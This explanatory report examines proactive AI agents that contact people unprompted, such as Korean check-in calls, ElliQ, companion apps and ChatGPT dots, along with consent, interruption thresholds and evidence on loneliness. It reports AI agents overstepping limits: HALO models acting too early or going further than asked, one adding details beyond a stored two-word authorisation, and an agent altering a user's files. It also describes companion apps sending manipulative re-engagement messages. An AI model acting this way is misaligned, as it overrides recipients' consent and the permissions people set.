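# AI agents that contact people first, and whether those people have consented

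## What are proactive AI agents, and whom do they contact?

A proactive AI agent is a system that decides whether and when to contact a person, without a request from that person at that moment. Most chatbots wait until someone types or speaks, but a proactive agent calls, texts or starts talking through a device in the person's home. Companies sell such agents to families who worry about an older relative, and local governments use them to look after residents who live alone. Since 2025, the makers of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT have been adding the same ability to their products. Some of the people these systems contact asked for it, while others were signed up by a relative or a public office.

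### Buyer, recipient and operator

In an ordinary case, a daughter who lives a few hours from her father signs him up for a daily call from an AI service. She enters his phone number and a few facts about him, such as that he follows baseball. The next morning his landline rings and an artificial voice asks how he slept. They talk for three minutes, and soon afterward the daughter receives a short written summary of how he seemed.

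The American company Onscreen sells a service of this kind, Joy Calls. According to GamesBeat's *Joy Calls launches nationwide as AI phone companion for seniors*, relatives supply personal information to steer the conversation, the system draws on earlier calls, and the family gets an update on the older person's mood and well-being after every call. The company planned to offer one call a day of up to three minutes for free, and up to five daily calls of up to 20 minutes each for $29.99 a month. An older person can also sign up alone.

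A check-in call is a phone call in which an AI voice asks someone how they are. It involves up to four parties. The buyer, here the daughter, arranges the service and may pay for it. The recipient, her father, is the person the agent contacts. The operator, Onscreen, runs the agent and handles what the father tells it. The fourth party is whoever reads the report, which here is the daughter again but elsewhere is a nurse or a social worker.

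These parties can want different things. The daughter wants to know that her father is eating. He may want company, or to be left alone, or he may like the company but object to the report. The operator needs the account to stay open, and the daughter is the one who can close it. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, in *Not in the Café*, explored these tensions with 37 residents, aged 70 to 94, of an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. In early 2025 they showed 19 of the residents drawn scenes of AI companions that start conversations. In one scene, a woman has family visiting, and the companion remarks aloud that she has not been to a community event in over a week. One resident called this "tattling" and added that "we didn't come here to report to our family what we do". Joy Calls offers families the kind of disclosure that this resident disliked. Residents were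 more open to health reminders if the older person had set the terms. They were reacting to drawings and a single group trial, and some might have changed their minds after living with a device for months.

A similar gap appears when the buyer is a public body. The Korean internet company Naver runs a check-in service for local governments, and NAVER (2026) published an estimate of the service's social value by researchers at Yonsei University. The researchers counted both the local governments and the people under their care as beneficiaries, but they sent their survey to the institutions, so officials answered for both groups. The report recommends a parallel survey of the people who receive the calls.

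### Timers, agents that choose and agents that act

Products that contact people first differ in how much the software decides on its own. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that researchers and designers use the word "proactive" both for simple reminders and for systems that anticipate a person's goals and act on them. ChatGPT, for example, now has functions of both kinds.

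The event that prompts an agent to make contact is its trigger, which may be a set time, an incoming message, a long silence or a sensor reading. A scheduled task leaves the least to the software, because the user picks the trigger and knows roughly what will follow. In June 2026 OpenAI rolled out a more capable version of ChatGPT's task scheduling, which handles one-time and recurring tasks such as reminders. *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day* (Sood, 2026) gave the limits as three active tasks on the Go plan and 15 on the Pro and Enterprise plans. By late August free users could also have three, and Plus and Pro subscribers could tie a task to an event such as a new email, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

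Other features let the model decide when to speak or what is worth saying. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), subtitled "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation", announced a feature that researches topics on its own and delivers updates based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) objected that not everyone would want a proactive chatbot, and that some users already found ChatGPT's memory of past chats intrusive.

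A year later, on 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. On 28 October it began to let them send text messages to the user's phone. Only Pro subscribers in the United States who have turned the feature on receive these texts, and a dot can text only its owner. Descriptions of what these subscribers have agreed to receive differ. *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* (Sood, 2026) describes the texts as news about things the user had asked the dot to monitor or work on. *ChatGPT release notes* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them more broadly, as "updates that may be relevant for you".

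Some agents can act as well as make suggestions. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* that a dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and can complete the next step of a job, though it asks for approval before sensitive actions. Meta, the owner of Facebook, presents its rival agent, Muse, in *Introducing Muse* (8 September 2026) as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas".

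In care services, the agent usually acts by telling somebody. ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) describes Chung Yun-hee, a 77-year-old South Korean woman who received a call from Naver's service in 2024 while she was vomiting and in severe abdominal pain. She managed a few words and ended the conversation. The system alerted a social worker, who arranged help, and surgeons operated on her for an acute hernia. Escalation is when an agent passes a concern to a relative, a care worker or an emergency service. It can save a life, and it also means that what a person tells the agent, or fails to tell it, may lead other people to intervene.

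If the daughter set a timer for nine o'clock, the agent, strictly speaking, did not decide when to call her father. But he did not ask for the call, whether she or the agent chose the time. The software also still decides what to say to him and whether his answers warrant an alert.

### Check-in calls, home devices and companion apps

Check-in calls have a longer record than the assistants, and the best documented are those of Naver's CLOVA CareCall. The calls ask about health, meals, sleep and mood, and refer back to earlier conversations. Naver launched a pilot in May 2022. Lee reported in *Naver 'Clova Care Call' Expands to Metropolitan Area Local Governments* that the plan for Seoul that year was to call 300 middle-aged and older people living alone, twice a week for six months, while officials monitored the conversations for signs of crisis. Futurium's *AI for people*, an undated page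 on a European Commission site, gives a later figure of about 15,000 single-person households and more than 70 local governments and medical or welfare institutions. By August 2024 the service had reached 128 cities, counties and districts, according to Asia Economy's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*; South Korea has 229. ICT&health put the volume in August 2026 at tens of thousands of older people called every day. These figures show how widely the service has spread, but they can't be used to calculate a growth rate because they count different things: households, governments and calls.

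Naver has also taken the service abroad, announcing an agreement with Izumo, a Japanese city short of care staff where nearly 30% of residents are 65 or older. 유 (2026) reported in November, in *네이버, 의료 AI 이어 시니어 케어까지···헬스케어 사업판 키운다*, that Naver Cloud had recently given CareCall its own terms of use and was extending it in South Korea from local governments into private health care. Other Korean firms sell directly to families. In August 2026 Cheongyeon, which also runs a cleaning business, launched a daily AI call that checks on a parent's routine and health. 백 (2026), in *AI가 부모님 말벗 된다...청연케어 안부콜 출시*, presents it as relief for people in their fifties and sixties with ageing parents. The United States also has many potential buyers, since about one in four adults there cares for a loved one, according to Spruill (2026), in *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning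 signs*.

European cities and companies are running smaller trials. Madrid's city council built PALOMA, a system that calls people over 75 who live alone to find out who is lonely or needs help. According to ICT&health, the system placed over 5,000 calls during the pilot, over 2,000 of them led to a full conversation, and 646 people then asked the city to follow up. In Finland, the company Vivonep is testing Aapo, which phones older people to talk about everyday life and memories.

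Cost explains much of the interest in proactive agents. ICT&health gives the example of a five-minute daily call to each of the 3.76 million residents of the Netherlands aged 65 or over. These calls would take about 313,000 hours a day. If a full-time worker can spend five hours a day on the phone, the calls would require roughly 63,000 workers and cost about €3.2 billion a year in wages, close to 9% of Dutch spending on long-term care. Software can hold the conversations in parallel and pass on only the cases that need a person.

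Devices in the home do similar work without the phone. ElliQ, a desktop companion, gives medication reminders, leads exercise routines and places calls to family, according to *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well?*, a guide from the US National Council on Aging. In South Korea the device is often a doll. One plush model was first developed in 2019 and tried out that year in Seoul's Mapo district. It is now in use in 124 local governments, according to 구's *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들… “챗봇 넘어 진짜 돌봄 로봇 필요* (2026). Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) describes a 78-year-old woman, Bang Chun-ja, whose doll greets her when she comes home and sings to her. She told the reporters that she prefers it to people.

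The remaining family is companion apps, which offer a continuing simulated relationship with an AI character, such as a friend, a partner or a figure from fiction. When a user goes quiet, the character may send an unprompted message to bring them back, known as a re-engagement message. Meta has worked on follow-up messages of this kind for its chatbots. The buyer and the recipient are usually the same person, and no relative receives a summary. The conflict of interest is between the user and the operator, who gains when the user returns, whether or not the user had a reason to.

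### What consent to contact means

A person consents to contact when their agreement meets five conditions. It is informed (they know what they are agreeing to), voluntary (nobody has pressed them into it), specific (it covers a particular kind of contact for a particular purpose), and revocable (they can take it back). They also have the capacity to understand and weigh the decision when they make it.

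These conditions attract little notice with an ordinary chatbot because the user opens each conversation, which shows that they want it. An agent that makes the first move relies instead on permission given earlier, which may have come from someone else. Zargham and colleagues list people's sense of control and consent over unsolicited actions among the things that evaluations of proactive systems often overlook.

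The father in the opening case gets no information about the service until he picks up the phone, when the conversation has already begun. He may quickly work out that the voice is artificial, but that does not tell him that a summary goes to his daughter afterwards. Some Korean recipients know the caller is a machine and still invite it to lunch. It is harder for an outsider to judge whether the father agrees voluntarily, since he may say yes to spare his daughter worry or because he depends on her for lifts to the doctor. A resident who depends on the council for other help may feel the same pressure to accept its calls.

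Permission for one kind of contact also tends to be used for others. CareCall asks people how they are, and local governments use the same calls for disaster guidance, damage checks and notices about policy. Someone who agreed to a friendly call about their sleep has not obviously agreed to those other uses, even though a flood warning may be useful. The dot's "updates that may be relevant" raise a milder form of the same problem, because the subscriber switched the texts on and can switch them off.

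Withdrawing is awkward for a recipient who does not hold the account. Hanging up ends one call but does not cancel the next day's, and it may even lead to more contact. Chung ended her call quickly, and the alert that followed was correct. But if the system raised the same alert about a man who hung up because he did not want to talk, a social worker would come looking for someone who had been trying to refuse.

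Capacity is the hardest condition to meet, because the people for whom families most want these services include people who are losing it. The GamesBeat writer who reported on Joy Calls wished such a service had existed for a mother who died with dementia. NCOA warns that cognitive decline leaves older users more exposed to scams, privacy loss and bad advice from AI. A man who agreed to the calls in March may have days in November when he doesn't remember agreeing, but he will still receive them.

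## How does an agent decide when to make contact?

When something triggers a proactive agent, the agent estimates whether the person needs anything and how disruptive an interruption would be. It then stays silent, sends a message or places a call. Anything it sends should still be true when it arrives, and the person's response changes what the agent does next time. Companies seldom let outsiders inspect how their products handle these steps, so most public knowledge of them comes from research papers and open-source programs.

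Suppose the daughter in the earlier example has put a motion sensor in her father's kitchen, and one morning it has detected no movement by ten o'clock. He may have fallen, slept late or gone out for breakfast. The agent doesn't know which, but must decide whether to disturb him.

### The trigger

Here the trigger is the lack of movement in the kitchen. It gives the agent a reason to consider contact but doesn't settle whether to make it. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls an intervention proactive only if the system could have stayed silent and chose something its instructions left open, such as the moment or the purpose. This definition excludes the daily nine o'clock call. It also excludes an escalation that a care service's rules require, because the system can't choose to stay silent.

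Many agents have no outside event to react to. They run on a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the language model at intervals to decide whether to act. In *A Life of Its Own* (November 2026), Feng, Xiao and Shen describe how developers set up such agents. They read the code and prompts (the written instructions to the model) in twelve open-source repositories: four companion systems, four assistants, one system that its makers offer for both purposes, and three add-on components. They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified companions of their own. They did not run the programs, which may behave differently in use, and they excluded closed commercial systems, so commercial companion apps may follow other rules.

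The companions and assistants in this sample use many of the same mechanisms but make contact for different reasons. Sentient, an assistant, uses a model to check each suggestion before sending it, based on timing, the user's priorities and earlier suggestions. GAIA, another assistant, acts unprompted only on explicit reminders and tasks it is tracking, not on things the user merely mentioned. Miru, a companion, may send a friendly greeting simply because the user has been quiet for some time or has not answered its last message. Miru's prompt encourages the model to read feelings into the silence, suggesting that a silent user may be holding back and that one who stays away for long may have grown cold. The assistants mostly use a user's absence to tidy up records.

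This difference affects how people can judge an interruption. They can dismiss a reminder if it isn't useful, but a message that only says the companion was thinking of them isn't presented as useful. Feng and colleagues suggest that declining such a message may feel more like rebuffing somebody than turning off a feature.

### Estimating need and the cost of interrupting

The standard way to make this decision dates from 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. There were four possible outcomes, because the user either wanted help or did not, and the program either acted or did not. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. The program should act when the expected utility of acting,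 which weights each outcome's utility by its probability, is higher than that of doing nothing.

Setting the two expected utilities equal gives the probability at which acting starts to pay:

p* = c / (c + b)

Here c is the harm of acting when the person doesn't want help, and b is the gain from acting when they do, both compared with doing nothing. If a needless interruption does little harm and missing a need does a lot, the threshold is low.

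Horvitz also let the program ask the user before acting. A needless question usually bothers people less than a needless action, but a question before a wanted action is still a small nuisance, so the program has two thresholds. It does nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is low, asks when it is in the middle, and acts when it is high. LookOut's users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves, so the person being interrupted could decide how high the probability had to be. The father can't do this if the settings belong to his daughter's account.

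The threshold also depends on the person's attention. Someone deep in another task loses more from a needless interruption, so c rises and the program needs to be surer before it acts. Someone in a hurry may be harmed more by missing help they want, in which case b rises and the threshold falls. Horvitz also found that people preferred to spend longer on a long email before accepting an offer of help, and LookOut could learn an individual user's delay by monitoring them as they worked.

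*Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a companion paper by Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel from the same year (reposted in 2013), applied this reasoning to notifications. It weighed the harm of interrupting someone now against the harm of delay. The model used the person's calendar, the time of day, office sounds and computer activity to estimate whether they were, say, in a meeting, writing or travelling. It then averaged the disruption an alert would cause across those possibilities. The benefit of an alert depended on when the person would otherwise have seen the message, so an alert was almost useless if they were about to check their email anyway.

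For the father, the equivalent question is when somebody would otherwise find out that he had fallen. If a neighbour looks in every day at noon, a call at ten gains two hours. If nobody is due until Thursday, the call gains days, so the agent can justify calling on weaker evidence, such as a lack of movement in the kitchen.

People also differ in how much they mind being interrupted. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, describes a study in which Rosenthal and colleagues asked mobile phone users about interruptions in different situations. Some didn't mind being interrupted at work and others found it seriously disruptive, so the researchers wanted a separate model for each user. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) tests the timing of AI contributions to group chats, using judgments from the people who were in the conversation. It allows for several acceptable moments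 and treats lasting disagreement between participants as a real difference in preference.

Better estimates of interruptibility usually require more monitoring. Horvitz and colleagues monitored the sound level in an office, and the daughter's service would need to know when her father sleeps, eats and goes out. Tang and colleagues list loss of privacy among the drawbacks of an intervention, along with interruption, burdensome questions and mistaken actions. An agent that watches a man all day to find a convenient time to call may harm him more than a badly timed call would.

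### Choosing between silence, a message and a call

Tang and colleagues extend Horvitz's comparison to agents that make many decisions over time. The agent cannot observe the person's needs, goals or willingness to be interrupted, so it assigns probabilities to them and updates these as evidence comes in. At each opportunity it can stay silent, ask a question, offer help or do something itself. It scores each option by its expected benefits, including long-term benefits that the person would endorse, minus its expected drawbacks. It stays silent unless a permitted action scores higher than silence, in which case it takes the highest-scoring one.

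An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the agent can stay silent, text the father or call him, and someone has given the outcomes these payoffs:

| Option | He needs nothing | He needs help | Expected value at need probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Message | −1 | +4 | −1 + 5p |
| Call | −3 | +8 | −3 + 11p |

A message is better than silence when −1 + 5p is greater than −10p, which happens when p is above 1/15, or about 7%. A call is better than a message when −3 + 11p is greater than −1 + 5p, which happens when p is above 1/3. Horvitz's formula gives the same results. For example, a needless message scores 1 less than silence and a needed one scores 14 more, so the first threshold is 1/(1 + 14). The lines for silence and a call cross at 1/7, but this doesn't affect the choice because a message is better than either there. The agent should therefore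 stay silent when p is below 1/15, send a message when it is between 1/15 and 1/3, and call when it is above 1/3.

The threshold depends on payoffs that somebody has to choose. With a missed need set at −10, the threshold is 1/15, and an agent that acts right at it will send fourteen out of fifteen messages when the father needs nothing. If the service had set a missed need at −2, the threshold would be 1/7. A company that scored every reply as a gain for itself would text sooner, even though the father's needs had not changed. Tang and colleagues warn against using engagement or acceptance as an automatic measure of success.

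The agent accounts for interruptibility by lowering the value of a call that would disturb the person. Suppose the father is probably asleep, and waking him takes off another 2 points whether or not he needs help. A call is then worth −5 if he doesn't need help and +6 if he does, so it beats a message only when p is above 2/3. At a probability of 0.5, the agent would call him in the afternoon but text him at night.

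In the table, the agent must act now or not at all. In the full model, an agent that stays silent can still act later, so silence can be worth more than the table suggests. If the probability of need is 0.1, a message is worth −0.5 and silence −1 on the table's figures, so the agent should text. But suppose the father is usually back from his walk by half past ten, the sensor will then show for certain whether something is wrong, and half an hour's delay reduces the value of a needed call from 8 to 7. Waiting is then worth 0.1 × 7, or 0.7, so the agent should wait. This depends on the delay doing little harm, which would not be true after a stroke.

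Language models do not yet make such choices reliably. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 400 constructed scenarios from everyday life in October. Each model could search a fictional person's emails, calendar, messages and files. It then had to choose whether to do nothing, draw the person's attention to something, prepare a step or carry it out. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 of the responses. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.88% of the time, and the worst did so 30.38% of the time.

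In 61.20% of the rejected responses, the model had stepped in too early or gone too far. Across all responses, models were almost three times as likely to act too early as too late. The two best models did nothing in about 30% of cases, while seven of the other eight did nothing in 5% or fewer. The remaining model did nothing in a fifth of cases but scored only 41.5%, so restraint alone was not enough. Pei and colleagues did not simulate users' replies or the effect of repeated contact, and their annotators had broadly similar backgrounds. Their results therefore show that models misjudge individual situations, but not how an older person would feel about repeated unnecessary calls.

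### Permission as a hard limit

So far the agent has been free to choose any option. Now suppose the father has agreed to messages but not to calls, and the probability of need is 0.5. The expected value is −5 for silence, +1.5 for a message and +2.5 for a call. The agent would otherwise call, but it sends a message instead and gives up one point of expected value. If the father had agreed to neither, the agent would have to stay silent, even though silence has by far the lowest expected value.

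Tang and colleagues get this result by removing forbidden options before the comparison starts. They also remove any option whose chance of severe harm exceeds a set limit. If a missing permission only added a penalty, a strong enough reason could always outweigh it. Suppose the penalty for an unauthorised call is 3. At a probability of 0.5, the call is worth −0.5 after the penalty, so the agent texts. At 0.9, the call is worth 3.9 after the penalty and a message 3.5, so the agent calls a man who said not to. It would override him whenever it was most confident, and *HALO* suggests that such confidence is often misplaced.

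A hard limit could leave the father on the floor with an unread text message. The model includes two ways to avoid this. An agent without permission for an action may still be allowed to ask for permission. People can also agree beforehand on an escalation rule, for instance that the agent calls the neighbour if a message goes unanswered after a missed breakfast. The agent then doesn't have to decide how to respond in an emergency, but someone has to discuss the rule with the father while he is well. Tang and colleagues add that their formula models utility and does not test whether an intervention is legally or ethically necessary.

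The system keeps permissions in a record, the survey's "permission ledger", that lists what the agent may do, for what purpose and until when. It changes this record only after verifying that the person has consented, changed the scope of an earlier consent or withdrawn it. If the father picks up and chats happily about baseball, the agent may raise its estimate of how welcome a call is at that hour, but it can't treat the chat as consent to calls on Sundays or to a summary for his daughter. Even if he says "ring any time", the system has to confirm what he meant before changing the record, so that a polite remark doesn't expand the agent's permissions.

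Other designs rely more on the user's behaviour. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), Oh and colleagues propose that an agent estimate a user's trust partly from how far the user lets it proceed, such as whether it may apply changes itself or must present them for approval. This behaviour is reasonable evidence of what the user likes. Under the stricter model, the agent could use that evidence to choose among permitted actions, but not to add new ones.

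A permission record also has to limit what the agent does after reading it. In one HALO scenario, the stored authorisation allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8-27B sent those two words, which the annotator accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive. No other software stopped the message. A record does not settle who may give permission, either. If a daughter ticked the box for calls to her father, the system can verify that someone consented, but not whether her father did.

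### Delivering a message that may be out of date

The reason for a message may disappear between the decision to send it and its delivery. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions having an interview the next day. The system schedules a good-luck message for that morning. The user then writes that the interview has been cancelled, but a simple timer sends the message anyway.

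Yang's remedy is a queue of planned messages that the system can revise until it sends them. The queue has Send entries, which hold text to send after a short interval, and Reconsider entries, which hold only a time at which the system will look at the situation again and perhaps write something. Yang recommends Reconsider entries for follow-ups hours or days ahead, because text written that early is likely to be out of date when it is sent.

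The system reviews the queue when the user writes, when an entry falls due, or when a heartbeat, which Yang calls a dialogue pacemaker, wakes it. A language model reads the latest conversation and proposes a plan. Code with fixed rules then checks that the plan accepts, cancels, replaces or reschedules every entry that has fallen due. If the user writes again while the model is working, the code discards the plan and starts over with the new message included. So in the interview case, the cancellation reaches the model before the system can send its good wishes. In Yang's illustration, the user also asks for some space. The heartbeat wakes the system that evening, but the system stays silent. Two days later it wakes again and asks how the user is doing.

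A model that may choose silence at every heartbeat could stay silent forever. Yang therefore lets the user switch on a limit on silence. The system sets a deadline from the user's preferences and the rules on how often it may make contact. After the deadline, the next valid plan must contain at least one message if outside rules on authorisation, quiet hours and frequency allow it. Quiet hours postpone the message, and switching the limit off cancels the requirement. Yang built a working prototype but did not test it with users.

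The limit conflicts with the rule that contact must be better than silence, because after the deadline the system has to write even if it has nothing worth saying. A deadline can be sensible for a check-in service. A daughter who hears nothing may assume her father is well, so an agent that keeps deciding not to call him is failing at its job. In a companion app, the same deadline makes the agent send a re-engagement message to someone who may have stopped writing on purpose. Yang leaves the choice to the user, which protects the recipient only if the recipient is the user.

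The last check before delivery can be in the program's code or only in the model's prompt, and Feng and colleagues found examples of both. Miru's code checks whether the user was recently active before it delivers a message the model has proposed. Sentient's code holds notifications during quiet hours, and the code of N.E.K.O, a companion, pauses contact after the user says goodbye. GAIA's prompt instructs the model to end a mistaken background run without notifying anyone, but no code enforces this, so the user gets the message if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

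An add-on called dylan-heartbeat makes sending a message the default. It prompts the model after a period of silence and normally pushes the model's reply to the user's phone without review, unless the model produces a particular marker. A model that omits the marker by mistake therefore sends a message, whereas Tang and colleagues would have the agent stay silent when in doubt. The user cannot tell from the conversation which default the agent follows.

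### What the reply changes

A reply gives the agent new evidence about the person, and a refusal should also limit what it does next. How far it does so varies widely in the programs that Feng and colleagues read:

| System | Purpose | What a "no" becomes | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O | Companion | A longer wait before the next invitation to a mini-game | Code |
| Leon | Assistant | Fewer similar suggestions, with longer gaps between them | Code, once a model has judged that the reply was a refusal |
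| GAIA | Assistant | An instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined | The model following its prompt |
| Miru | Companion | A note in the agent's record of the relationship | How the model later reads the note |

In N.E.K.O, the refusal expires and the invitations resume. Leon's rule lasts longer, but a model has to interpret the reply first and could read "maybe later" as either a refusal or an invitation to try again. Miru's note may affect how the agent treats the user long after the exchange, and the researchers found no code that shows the note to the user. They recommend storing refusals as fixed rules instead. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026) lists related research ideas, such as a budget for interruptions.

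Learning from replies has a further problem, which Tang and colleagues call selective feedback. The agent finds out whether a person accepted contact, but when it stays silent, it usually does not find out whether they needed help. An agent trained on acceptance will therefore favour moments when people readily say yes. If the father is talkative at ten in the morning and curt in the evening, it will learn to call at ten, even if he tends to fall in the evening. A high acceptance rate can also come from choosing easy-going people or from persuasive default settings.

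To learn whether contact helps, researchers would have to compare it with silence in similar situations, for example by randomizing whether the agent calls when either choice is safe. They would also have to follow the same people over time. Of the thirteen test sets and studies that Tang and colleagues compare in detail, eleven record no outcomes for people, and the other two record only short sessions.

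The interviews in *A Life of Its Own* suggest that knowing how an agent works does not make its contact feel mechanical. All ten participants were women aged 19 to 37 found through one social media platform, and nine described their agents as romantic partners. One of them had set a timer to wake her agent. She was moved when the agent once searched the website of a school she had mentioned regretting not attending. She said that "waking him up was programmed", while the search was "something he decided at that moment". Another participant cut down her agent's instructions at what she called its "strong suggestion".

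The women tended to set firm limits after something had gone wrong. One gave her agent read-only access to her files after it had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. These women had built or modified their agents and could change the settings when they wanted, which a recipient who does not hold the account usually cannot do.

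## Do check-in calls and companion devices help older people?

Check-in calls and companion devices are popular with many of the older people who keep using them. The evidence that they reduce loneliness is much weaker, and the evidence that they catch emergencies comes mostly from individual cases. Surveys of satisfied users and counts of answered calls cannot settle either question.

### What a completed call shows

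Officials may be wrong to assume that someone who answers a check-in call and gets through the questions is well. *AI health calls fail when conversations stay rigid* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research that casts doubt on this assumption. The researchers analysed transcripts of calls that two public services in Seoul made in 2024. One service used a language model that could hold an open-ended conversation, and the other followed a fixed script. The researchers measured replies in eojeol, the units between spaces in written Korean, and sorted recipients into high- and low-engagement groups.

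The high-engagement group averaged 1.36 eojeol per turn and the low-engagement group 0.50, which suggests that people in the second group often gave no reply the system could record. The researchers used reply length to define the groups, so this gap was inevitable and the content of the replies is more informative. Words for pain, anxiety and resignation were 2.7 to 3.4 times as frequent in the high-engagement group, after the researchers adjusted for reply length. Polite thanks were about equally frequent in both groups, so an official can learn little from a recipient's thanks about whether that person is in pain. Replies grew longer over repeated calls only in the high-engagement group.

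Yesil concludes that rigid scripts suppress signs of distress. The study gives this some support, because users of the open-ended service were more likely to be in the high-engagement group. But the word counts compare talkative people with quiet ones rather than comparing the two services, and recipients were not randomly assigned to a service. People in pain may also have more to say. A quiet recipient may be well, hard of hearing or unwilling to tell a machine about their pain, and a short transcript looks much the same in each case.

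Scripted calls can also record wrong answers. In *Patient Perspectives on Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management*, people with an irregular heartbeat described automated calls that accepted only set responses. Some questions did not apply to them, and without an option to say so, they sometimes had to choose an answer that did not fit.

Many older people give brief answers even when the system allows longer ones. In *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls*, Khor and Choi analysed three months of CareCall conversations with 2,727 people in Jeongeup, a rural area of South Korea. They sorted users into six types using 17 measures, including vocabulary, emotional tone and the proportion of silence. The largest group, 24% of users, answered reliably but spoke little. Another 23% dealt with the calls briefly and efficiently.

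If a quarter of recipients say very little on an ordinary day, a short call is a poor warning sign on its own, even though a few strained words were enough to prompt a correct alert when Chung Yun-hee had a hernia. A short call is a stronger sign when the person usually chats.

### Whether people like the contact

The highest completion figures come from a small pilot in which an AI agent phoned people aged 65 and over once a week, using the cloned voice of a relative or friend they had nominated. Cloning voices in this way raises its own ethical questions. *Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices* (Noufi and Ravi, 2026) reports that all 36 people who began the eight-week programme finished it, and that together they completed 284 of 288 scheduled calls.

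Payment covered only those eight weeks. Over the next three weeks, eight of the 36 people called the agent again, ten times in total. This was a harder test of interest because people now had to place the calls themselves, but it suggests that near-perfect attendance overstates how much they wanted the conversations.

Noufi and Ravi enrolled 49 adults in the pilot, but 13 never started the calls. The paper reports a starting rate of 94.7%, which is 36 out of 38; out of all 49, the rate is 73%. Noufi and Ravi name recruiting voice donors as the main barrier to expanding the service, which may be why some of the 13 never started. Participants who did start complained more about whose voice the agent used than about its personality or memory. They responded best to the voices of siblings and adult children, though only four participants heard a sibling's voice.

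People also differ over companion devices. Kang, Kim and Pelish interviewed nine people who had received ElliQ, a desktop companion robot, free from a local office for ageing (*Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People*). Seven had kept it and found it helpful for loneliness, though not for physical health. Two had returned it because of drawbacks such as invasion of privacy.

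ElliQ starts conversations several times a day. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, report that these prompts surprised or annoyed some users. They found ElliQ best suited to people who live alone and do not consider themselves socially active. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which some older people found other proactive robots rude, intrusive or patronising.

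### Whether the contact reduces loneliness

The most widely repeated figure is a 95% reduction in loneliness among ElliQ users. The Robot Report attributed it to a pilot run by New York State's Office for the Aging, and *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (Small, 2026) repeated it as late as February 2026. According to Broadbent and colleagues, it comes from 107 people who had the device for at least 30 days.

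The 95% figure is probably the share of users who felt less lonely, not the amount by which their loneliness fell. The company reports on ElliQ's blog that the device reduced loneliness for 95.9% of the people who answered an overlapping survey. Each of them may have felt only slightly less lonely.

Broadbent and colleagues, who include staff of ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, report a lower figure, with 80% of respondents agreeing or strongly agreeing that they felt less lonely with the robot. The company's higher number may also count people who agreed only somewhat. ElliQ itself asked the survey questions, which may have made users reluctant to criticize it. Of the 278 people asked, 173 replied, and they had used the robot on more days than those who did not reply. If none of the other 105 felt less lonely, the share among everyone asked would be about 50%.

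The survey asked people to judge the robot's effect and had no comparison group. Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next step would be a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the device. A trial register lists one such study, Veeva's *Effects of a proactive social robot for older adults in reducing loneliness*, in which the comparison group receives its robots later. Washington State is already paying for ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The payments began in 2026, according to *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026). Two of that paper's authors work for Intuition Robotics. The paper acknowledges that long-term data on older people's use of AI tools do not yet exist.

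A comparison group matters because people often sign up when they feel especially lonely, and some would have felt better a month later anyway. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 studies of robots, voice assistants and chatbots that measured people before and after use. It found a mild to moderate improvement in loneliness, but that figure includes any improvement that would have happened without the technology.

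*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) pooled only randomised trials, eight in all, with 611 participants. Three of the trials measured loneliness. People with the technology were an estimated 0.67 standard deviations less lonely than people without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.57 standard deviations less lonely to 1.23 more lonely. That range includes both a large benefit and serious harm, so the three trials don't establish whether the technology reduces loneliness.

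The same review found a small reduction in depression (0.25 standard deviations) across seven trials. The review's eight trials tested products such as companion robots, a home voice assistant and computerised memory training, but not phone calls. Products that exercised the mind gave more consistent results than those that offered company. These findings are therefore weak support for a daily call about sleep and meals.

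Four other trials come closer to the question. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) describes a trial in which people living alone in and around Tokyo received a small talking robot. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (ISRCTN, 2025) is the registry entry for a Seoul National University trial of AI calls. The other two trials used human callers. *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Hong Kong, and *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program* (Hernández-López, García-González and colleagues, 2025) describes one in south-eastern Spain.

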